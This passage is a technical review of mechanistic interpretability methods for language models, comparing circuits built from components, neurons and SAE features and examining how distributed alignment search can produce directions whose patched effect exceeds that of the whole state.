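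$$\text{active features} \ll \text{neurons} \ll \text{features}$$

A case with three features and two neurons shows what this does to an ablation. Let the features have the directions

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only feature 2 is present, the readings are 1 for feature 2 and −1/2 for the other two, and setting negative values to zero removes the interference. If features 2 and 3 are both present, each reads as only 1/2, so the scheme needs features that rarely occur together.

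Zeroing the first neuron deletes feature 1 and lowers the readings of features 2 and 3 to 3/4. Zeroing the second leaves feature 1 intact but turns features 2 and 3 into (−1/2, 0), which makes them indistinguishable to the later layer. Each feature has its own direction, but no single-neuron ablation affects only one feature.

### Connections and learned features

If a head sends useful information to only one later head, a circuit made of edges instead of nodes can include just that connection. To compare circuits made of different units, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for localization methods, count a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only part of a node's output, its edges count in proportion:

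$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of numbers in the output of node $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of numbers that the circuit includes. For a head with 100 outgoing edges and an output of 768 numbers, the whole head has size 100, one edge has size 1, and one number in its output has size 100/768, or about 0.13.

They then score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. With $m$ for the logit difference, $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated, a circuit's faithfulness is

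$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The score is the average distance between $f$ and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, node attribution patching 0.38, and edge attribution patching 0.03. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor result for nodes to the many edges that each node adds to the circuit. The gap partly reflects how they measure size, but it also shows that much of a node's output is unnecessary for the task.

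Researchers can also learn new units from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, of which only a few are active on any input:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A learned unit can span several built-in ones. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on all the heads of a layer together, so that one feature could draw on several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention heads with a larger set of learned heads, some of which are specific to arithmetic.

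An experimenter who ablates SAE features must also decide what to do with the error, the part of an activation that the features don't reconstruct. Suppose an activation of 10 consists of 7 from features and 3 from error. If the experimenter removes every feature and keeps the error, 3 remains, and the model may still use it. If the experimenter removes the error too, the damage includes the loss of information that no feature represents. One common solution is to compute the error in the intact run and add it back unchanged in the ablated run. With an SAE at every layer, this also restores some information from the intact run after each ablation, which can make the damage look smaller. Another solution is to treat the error as a unit that a circuit may include, but then the circuit may rely on something nobody has interpreted.

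### Components against neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani compared components (attention heads and MLP blocks) with single MLP neurons on the same six tasks. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

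1. Score every unit on each of 1,000 prompts, with EAP-IG or relevance patching, the two gradient-based methods described earlier. Keep the top 10% for each prompt.
2. Form the consensus circuit $S$ from the units that appear in at least half of these per-prompt circuits $C_i$.
3. Measure reuse, the average share of a per-prompt circuit that the consensus circuit covers, $|S \cap C_i| / |C_i|$.
4. Set the consensus circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts. Do the same for a random control set from outside the circuit, matched in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks. Necessity is the accuracy with the control removed minus the accuracy with the circuit removed, divided by the intact accuracy.
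5. Compare the damage with that from removing other tasks' circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when the experimenter removes task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac15\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers addition performance by 60 percentage points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 30 on average, the gap is 30 points.

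| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Average specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits varied little from prompt to prompt but were barely specific to their task. Neuron circuits were far more task-specific under both zero and mean ablation, but they included only a small part of what the methods found on any one prompt.

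The necessity scores for EAP-IG's component circuits warrant some caution. The published circuit sizes imply that these circuits contained more than half of the MLP blocks in every model, which leaves too few blocks outside the circuit to build a control with the same mix of components. The specificity gap is unaffected because it doesn't use the control.

Low reuse also doesn't mean that the model solves each prompt differently. On IOI, removing the consensus circuit of neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the study with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent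 the sentence template and that the features selecting the name vary with the prompt. In such a case, a consensus circuit can miss the mechanism because it keeps only components shared across prompts.

In other respects, SAE features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse in Gemma 2 2B was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were 28.3% and 29.7% of the intact accuracy, compared with −0.2% for components. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller, but a dictionary with four times as many features did not make them more stable. The SAEs also left up to 53% of the activation variance at one layer unexplained, and the experiment held the unexplained part of the activations at its intact value.

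Mueller and colleagues also found no advantage for SAE features when they tested whether swapping selected units between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. On easy ARC questions in Gemma 2 2B, swaps meant to transfer the answer worked 70% of the time with SAE features and 82% with the ordinary coordinates of the residual stream, averaged over layers.

### When the method matters more than the task

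The two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, identified different parts as belonging in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. For circuits of 24 units each, these values correspond to about 17 and 9 shared units. With neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16.

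EAP-IG selected MLP blocks disproportionately. They made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma models, and up to 41% in Llama-3.2-3B, where they are about 4% of all components. A researcher who compared an EAP-IG circuit for addition with a relevance-patching circuit for IOI could therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks. Low specificity under EAP-IG may also result as much from this bias towards MLP blocks as from the model itself.

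### What "the top 10%" contains

Li and Subramani kept the top 10% at every granularity, but 10% amounts to very different things for different units, as the table shows for Gemma 2 2B.

| Unit | Number in the model | Top 10% on one prompt | Average consensus circuit (EAP-IG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 234 | 24 | about 23 |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | about 24,000 | about 2,200 |
| SAE features | 425,984 | about 1,100 to 3,100 | about 230 |

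The features' 10% is smaller because it counts only features whose activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. Components and neurons differ more. On addition, the top 10% of components in this model included an average of 23.7 of its 26 MLP blocks, which hold 91% of all MLP neurons, while the consensus circuit of neurons held about 0.9% of them. Ablating "the top 10%" therefore removes nearly all of the model's MLP computation when the units are components, but only about a hundredth of it when they are neurons.

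These sizes alone explain some of the overlap between tasks. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, and a model without 22 of its MLP blocks is unlikely to do well on any task. Specificity also depends on circuit size even when the unit stays the same. When Li and Subramani raised the cutoff from 10% to 30%, the neuron circuits' specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG. When they lowered it to 1%, the component circuit for addition became specific in most models. The difference between 0.7 and 29.4 points therefore reflects both the use of finer units and the removal of much less of the model.

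Neuron circuits differ greatly in size even at the same cutoff. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's consensus circuit had about 170 neurons for challenging ARC questions and about 6,900 for the colour questions. Removing the smaller circuit still reduced accuracy on its task by more than half. Because that circuit has so few neurons, this is a more impressive localization result than it appears from the percentages alone.

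A fair comparison of concentration would measure the size of every circuit in a common unit, such as the weighted edge count above or the share of the model's activations that the experimenter replaces. It would then compare the sizes at which circuits made of each kind of unit reach the same faithfulness, say 80%. Testing random sets of the same size would show how much of that faithfulness any units could achieve. Plotting faithfulness against size would be better still, since one kind of unit may do better for small circuits and another for large ones.

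The number of parts a task needs and how widely they are spread are worth reporting separately, because no common unit combines them. In the opening example, these quantities are 30 neurons and ten blocks. SAE features need a count as well as a percentage, because researchers choose how many features to train, and a larger dictionary can make the same number of features look like a smaller share of the model.

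### How few neurons are enough?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because earlier comparisons with SAEs used an MLP block's outputs rather than its neurons. Each output is a mixture of all the block's neurons, measured along one of the residual stream's arbitrary axes. The neurons themselves come one step earlier, before the block's final matrix. There, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, although superposition has the opposite effect.

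Arora and colleagues compared neurons with MLP outputs on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". They scored units on 300 pairs of prompts, kept those with the highest average scores, and replaced all others of the same kind with their means on 40 new pairs. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. These circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. In a version of the test without matched prompts, which used zeros instead of means, neurons again gave the smallest circuits.

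The total of 200 includes a neuron once for each token position where it is active, so one neuron active at three positions adds three. This makes the result more striking, because the pool of possible units is several times larger than the number of neurons. However, the test ablates only MLP neurons, so the 200 are enough with the help of all the model's attention heads, not by themselves.

Two hundred neurons suffice here, while in Li and Subramani's study the neurons shared across prompts covered only 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. The studies measure different things. Arora and colleagues average scores over prompts built from fixed templates and test whether the highest-scoring units are enough. Li and Subramani take some 24,000 or more neurons for each prompt and count how many recur. A small, stable group could account for most of the behavior while thousands of weaker neurons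 vary from prompt to prompt. That can't be the full explanation, because neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse even when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%. The gap may also reflect the task, since agreement is simple and the words that matter always occupy the same positions.

Some neurons keep one role across prompts. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a neuron in layer 23 that responds to text about state capitals. Changing this neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions. As with fact editing, this shows that the neuron can control the answer but doesn't establish where the knowledge is located.

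### Units too coarse, or machinery that tasks share?

The overlap between component circuits has two possible explanations. The tasks may use different neurons or directions that lie in the same blocks, in which case the units are too coarse to separate them. Or the tasks may use the same computation, and no finer unit would separate them.

The neuron results favour the first reading. The neuron circuits of most pairs of tasks overlapped by at most 0.19 in any model, and the main exception was the two halves of ARC, which are nearly the same task. But these circuits are a much smaller share of the model, and small sets overlap less by chance. Their effects were also not cleanly separate. In Gemma 2 2B, addition and the three multiple-choice tasks still lost 26–31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were removed.

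Other results suggest that tasks really do share components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in EAP-IG's circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. If the MLP blocks in each circuit had been chosen at random, only about three of the model's 28 would be expected to appear in all six, given the circuits' published sizes. The overlap is therefore larger than circuit size alone explains, though a scoring method that always favours the same blocks could also produce it.

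The three shared heads plausibly have roles that are useful in any task. One puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, where heads often attend when they have no information to move. Another puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI, which are the tokens that matter for those tasks. Li and Subramani did not determine what the 14 MLP blocks do.

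They also removed the shared and unshared parts of each pair of component circuits separately, using only components that appeared on every prompt. Only addition's unshared components were specific to their task. When they were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and other tasks lost 25%. For the other five tasks, removing the unshared components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. One might expect unshared components to be specific if the only problem were that the units are too coarse, but many of these components may be noise from the scoring method.

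Mondorf and colleagues provide clearer evidence of sharing in the string-editing model mentioned earlier, because they knew which operations shared steps. Several circuits found for other operations, including repeating a string and swapping its first and last characters, could also copy a string accurately. This is better evidence of sharing than overlapping units, since two circuits can contain the same unit for different reasons. The model was small and trained only on these operations, so it may share more than a general language model does.

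Attention heads studied without MLP blocks can look much more specific than Li and Subramani's component circuits. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* estimates each head's importance by ablating many random subsets of heads and fitting a regression that favours few important heads. Zeroing the top five heads lowered scores on the chosen capability by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated ones. The study also found "universal" heads whose removal damages many tasks, so the same model seems to contain both specific and general heads. Keeping only the task-specific heads and removing most of the others led to poor performance. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) similarly found that changing where some heads attended improved translation across several languages and kinds of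 word relation.

A shared part can also hurt performance on some tasks. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched three models of about 3 billion parameters for sets of up to three heads whose removal improves a task. They chose the heads on one set of examples and tested their removal on another. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was for arithmetic in SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%, and most of the others were between 1 and 3 percentage points.

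Nguyen and colleagues analyse a small attention model with two equally weighted tasks to explain how training could produce such a head. The input for both tasks includes a signal $U$, which is 1 or −1. The correct output doesn't depend on $U$ in the first task and includes an added term $aU$ in the second. The best compromise is to add $\tfrac{a}{2}U$ in both, which gives a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each task. They prove that training from small random weights can concentrate this added term in one head. Removing that head lowers the first task's error to 0 and raises the second's to $a^2$.

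Ablating finer units would not separate the two tasks in this model. Both use the same signal along the same direction, so ablating that direction has the same effect as ablating the head. The analysis doesn't establish that heads in the three language models work this way. Those heads could have a useful role and a harmful one in different directions, and an experimenter could then remove the harmful role and keep the useful one.

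## Can one direction have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it?

Suppose each of 100 neurons outputs 1 for a positive film review and −1 for a negative one, and a later layer adds their outputs. Removing one neuron lowers the total for a positive review from 100 to 99, so no single neuron seems to matter. But the neurons always change together, along the direction that weights them all equally, and removing that direction brings the total to 0. Whether the function looks distributed or localized therefore depends on whether we remove single neurons or directions.

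Localizing a function in one direction is easier than it sounds, because the layer has 100 neurons but infinitely many directions. If the later layer only computes a weighted sum, removing the direction of its weights always makes the sum zero. What a one-direction result means therefore depends on how the researcher found the direction.

### Ablating, patching and learning a direction

Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 and $a$ an activation. The number $v^\top a$ measures how far the activation extends along $v$, and zero ablation of the direction subtracts that much:

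$$a - (v^\top a)\,v$$

Patching takes the value from another run instead. If the model runs on a base prompt and the new value comes from a source prompt, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{base}} + (v^\top a_{\text{source}} - v^\top a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The part of the activation orthogonal to $v$ keeps its base value. In the example, $v$ has 100 entries of 0.1, and $v^\top a$ is 10 for a positive review and −10 for a negative one. Patching from a negative review into a positive one adds −20 × 0.1 = −2 to every neuron, which turns each 1 into −1.

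An experimenter can patch several perpendicular directions at once by putting them in the columns of a matrix $V$ and computing $a_{\text{base}} + VV^\top(a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})$. When $V$ has as many columns as the state has dimensions, this patches the whole state.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the directions by training. For example, it can search for directions that represent the subject's number, which determines whether a model should continue with "is", as in "The pilot near the trees", or "are", as in "The pilots near the trees".

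1. State a hypothesis, such as that the model stores whether the subject is plural at a certain layer and token, and uses this to choose the verb.
2. Collect pairs of base and source prompts, and work out which verb the hypothesis predicts if the stored number comes from the source.
3. Multiply both states by a rotation matrix $R$, which describes them in new coordinates. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, rotate back, and let the rest of the model run.
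4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the predicted verb more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. On new pairs, count how often the patched model gives the predicted verb. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

With $k = 1$, step 3 is the direction patch above. The researcher has to choose $k$ in the original method. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns $k$ during training.

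### A direction that uses an unused route

A search that rewards a changed output may find a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three neurons:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

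| Direction patched | Neurons after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but stays constant across inputs. Patching either of these two neurons alone leaves the output unchanged, but patching a direction that combines them produces exactly the source's output. This happens because the source differs from the base along the first neuron, and the patch adds part of that difference to the second. An experimenter who judged by the output could conclude that the first two neurons carry the signal.

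Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). Their paired prompts differed only in which of the two names came first. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use that signal. The original IOI study found that this block contributed little.

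They trained one DAS direction on the 3,072 neuron activations of that block and another on the residual stream after the layer, both at the final token. They counted an intervention as successful if it made the model prefer the wrong name. A 100% fall in the logit difference leaves the model with no preference on average.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
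| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that the block's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP state slightly increased it. The block's final matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the state cannot affect its output. Most of the direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. The test prompts used new names and a new template, so the effect was not limited to the sentences used to train DAS.

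A further test used an MLP block with random weights. A direction was trained on that block's activations, and the change that patching it produced was added to the real block's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original direction had. The effect therefore seems to depend on the block's position between the two groups of heads, not on anything the block learned.

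They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the whole MLP state had little effect. They also approximated ROME's fact edits with interventions on single directions. These interventions worked similarly to the edits in layers 20 to 35, but failed when the ignored component was removed. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had not located them.

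### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as facts about how a network represents information across many neurons. As an example, they use a small network that checks whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The network carries out the expected steps exactly, but only along directions that mix neurons, so a search limited to single neurons would miss those steps.

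They also object to the test that removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output. In the three-neuron network, the output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1). The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which lies along (0, 2, 1), and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output. Patching with only (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This is only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the neuron that carries the signal.

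This result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length 1 would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling brings the output back to 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output reads the same part of both. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third neuron does. So they are right that the test cannot identify the true direction in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the block's output reads up to 768 dimensions. The comparison with whole-state patching does not depend on this test.

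They also object to the experiments. They argue that finding a direction that flips 4.2% of answers in a model that gets over 90% right amounts to finding nothing. They add that a percentage fall in logit difference can mislead, since going from a probability of 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. That example hardly applies here, because the original logit difference averaged about 3.5 and nearly halving it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues also note that several components usually share a signal, so changing one may not flip the answer. The objection to the fact experiment is stronger, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts and may not work for any others.

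Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and mostly agreed about the location. One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had an accuracy of 70%, up from 11% before that layer, while the MLP state had 4%. Each head in the layer scored 0% on its own, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. Name position therefore looks concentrated in one direction but spread over many heads. Accuracy exaggerates the spread, because a head that supplies a third of the change needed to flip an answer may flip none by itself.

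Both sides agree that this MLP block contributes little to the model's normal answer, but they disagree about what to call a direction that has an effect when the whole state has none. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the block could contain two real signals that cancel, but they consider this unlikely because the same cancellation would have to happen in almost every MLP block between two communicating heads.

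### When a part exceeds the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) derive a general rule for such cases in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Let $\Delta$ be the source state minus the base state, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference (here the source prompt's answer minus the base prompt's) with respect to the state. If the output changes linearly with the state, whole-state patching has the effect that attribution patching estimates,

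$$G = w^\top\Delta$$

and patching along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

The second factor is how far the patch moves the state along $d$, and the first is how strongly the output responds. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are perpendicular directions that together span the whole state, then

$$\sum_{j=1}^n e(d_j) = w^\top\Delta = G$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together shift the output in the opposite direction.

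For a two-dimensional example, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the input changes the state. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, at about (0.924, 0.383). Its effect is 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1.

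The extra 0.207 comes from changing the state's second coordinate, which affects the output but is the same for both prompts. Patching the whole state moves it by (1, 0), while patching only the best direction moves it by (0.854, 0.354). Also patching the perpendicular direction would move the second coordinate back by 0.354.

If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on the only coordinate that changes. Patching along the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes still has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion from the three-neuron network, with the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant.

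In general, if $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ and is less than 90°, the largest effect of any single direction is

$$\frac{e_{\max}}{G} = \frac12\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\Big)$$

At 45° this ratio is 1.207, and at 80° it is about 3.4. A direction can therefore have several times the effect of the whole state without isolating the function more cleanly.

### Tests on fourteen models

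Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the rule on 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment, factual recall and IOI, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the readout, the final token's state after the last layer. Replacing that whole state gives exactly the same output as replacing the entire prompt, so its correct value is known to be the effect of replacing the prompt, which they call the total effect, $T$.

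DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired answer. If whole-state patching raises that probability to 90%, the loss is 0.105. A direction that raises it to 99% has a loss of 0.010, so training moves toward that direction even though the model itself never assigns the answer such a high probability.

With this loss, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ across models. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, keeping the same starting directions. Training with a squared error that targeted $T$ gave effects that differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0%. Training to match the model's full next-token distribution on the source prompt gave median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$. Most of the excess therefore came from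 the objective.

The formula also predicted how large the excess could become. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the state was 79.7°. This angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect of a single direction to within a median of 2.1–5.6% per model. (This excludes Gemma-2-9B, which limits its final logits in a way that makes the linear approximation less accurate.)

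Changes of noun don't explain the excess. Some grammar pairs, such as "senators" and "minister", changed the noun as well as its number, which could have reduced the whole-state effect, but pairs that changed only the number gave almost the same excess. Ordinary overfitting can't explain it either, because on IOI sentences with two names, DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 13 models tested on new templates.

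The correct value inside the network is not known in advance, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of patching the whole state at each site. They tested words or phrases at every second layer of six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites where the two prompts' states could differ.

One example is a review that ends "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 with the state from a negative review had an effect of only about 0.1 $T$. Patching only the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86 $T$.

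Much of this difference came from attention. A direction can make later heads attend more to the patched word even when the whole state does not. Holding attention weights at their base-run values reduced the effect at "cherished" from 0.86 to 0.09 $T$. Across all sites, this removed 58% of DAS's total excess but kept 90% of the total whole-state effect.

At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. The DAS effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 $T$. They resemble what Grant and colleagues call pernicious divergence, where an intervention activates a normally inactive pathway.

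The objective also determined the result inside the network. Training with a squared error whose target was $T$ produced effects well above those of whole-state patching at most sites, while using the site's own whole-state effect as the target produced effects close to that value. Many directions can have the same effect, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them, so the second result doesn't mean that training found the direction the network uses.

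### What the CausalGym ranking measures

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, ranks seven methods of finding a direction by how much the directions they find affect the model's output on 29 grammar tasks. Distributed alignment search (DAS) ranks first. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by the benchmark's scores for whole-state patching and found median ratios of 2.1 to 3.1 across model sizes.

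They also found a mistake in the released code that swapped the token positions of the base and source prompts, affecting 19 tasks. After they corrected it, simple methods such as the difference between two average states scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching and every other method on all 19 tasks, at each of the five model sizes they re-ran.

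DAS outscored whole-state patching because it had a larger effect at the same sites, not because it found better ones. The researchers rebuilt the maps in six models and measured whole-state patching at the sites where DAS scored best. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there as at its own best sites. Some of the benchmark's conclusions also held with whole-state patching. In Pythia-1B, for example, it showed the same route by which a word like "no" permits a later "ever".

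Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that one sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B scored 109.8% at a site where the whole state scores exactly 100%. A re-run gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because that interval includes 100%, the direction may not have a larger effect than the whole state.

Benchmarks that score accuracy can fail to show that a direction has a larger effect than the whole state. If patching the whole state already gives the right answer on every pair, patching a direction with three times the effect gets the same score. Researchers then also need to measure the logit difference.

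### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same site.

1. Measure the whole-state effect with a confidence interval. Patch the site alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, in case it needs that part to have an effect. Use whichever gives the site the larger effect, choosing on the training pairs and measuring on the test pairs.
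2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the learned effect is positive but the whole-state effect is not reliably above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention held fixed. At a site inside the network, the whole check needs at most five patched runs per pair and no gradients. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects given as multiples of $T$. The last row comes from a different sentence, about a doctor using the word "vaccination".

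| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 0.43 |

The check would have caught the illusory MLP direction in GPT-2 small, where the whole state had no positive effect. But it compares only sizes, so it can't show that the network uses a given direction. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state and would pass. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has about 1.14 times the effect of the whole state. That excess is not a reason to reject it, given the other evidence. The heads that signal name position write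 to this direction, and it is close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention.

A whole-state effect of zero is also ambiguous. Suppose the change is (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −1). The first coordinate has an effect of 1 and the second −1, which looks like two real signals that cancel. Rotating the axes by 45° turns this into the earlier case of a disconnected coordinate and a dormant one, up to scale. The effects on these prompts can't distinguish the two descriptions, so a researcher would need other evidence, such as separate heads that write the two signals or other prompts that change one signal without the other.

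Whole-state patching is also an imperfect standard because, like all patching inside the network, it mixes two prompts. In Pythia-410M, patching the adjective and verb in sentiment prompts had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt. The check can also miss a function that depends on three or more parts of the sentence together.

### More flexible maps

DAS rotates the state before swapping coordinates. If a network stores a variable along a curve, no rotation will isolate it, so a researcher might allow more flexible maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof requires, among other things, that different inputs always produce different states, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output.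 A sufficiently complicated map can then send each swapped state to one that gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

They trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal. Using rotations, they found the intermediate comparisons much harder to locate in the third layer than in the earlier ones. When they used non-linear maps instead, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent localization disappeared.

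Non-linear maps also reached 100% accuracy on IOI in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, though the theorem does not specify how flexible a map may be. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's accuracy during training more closely, but sometimes exceeded it.

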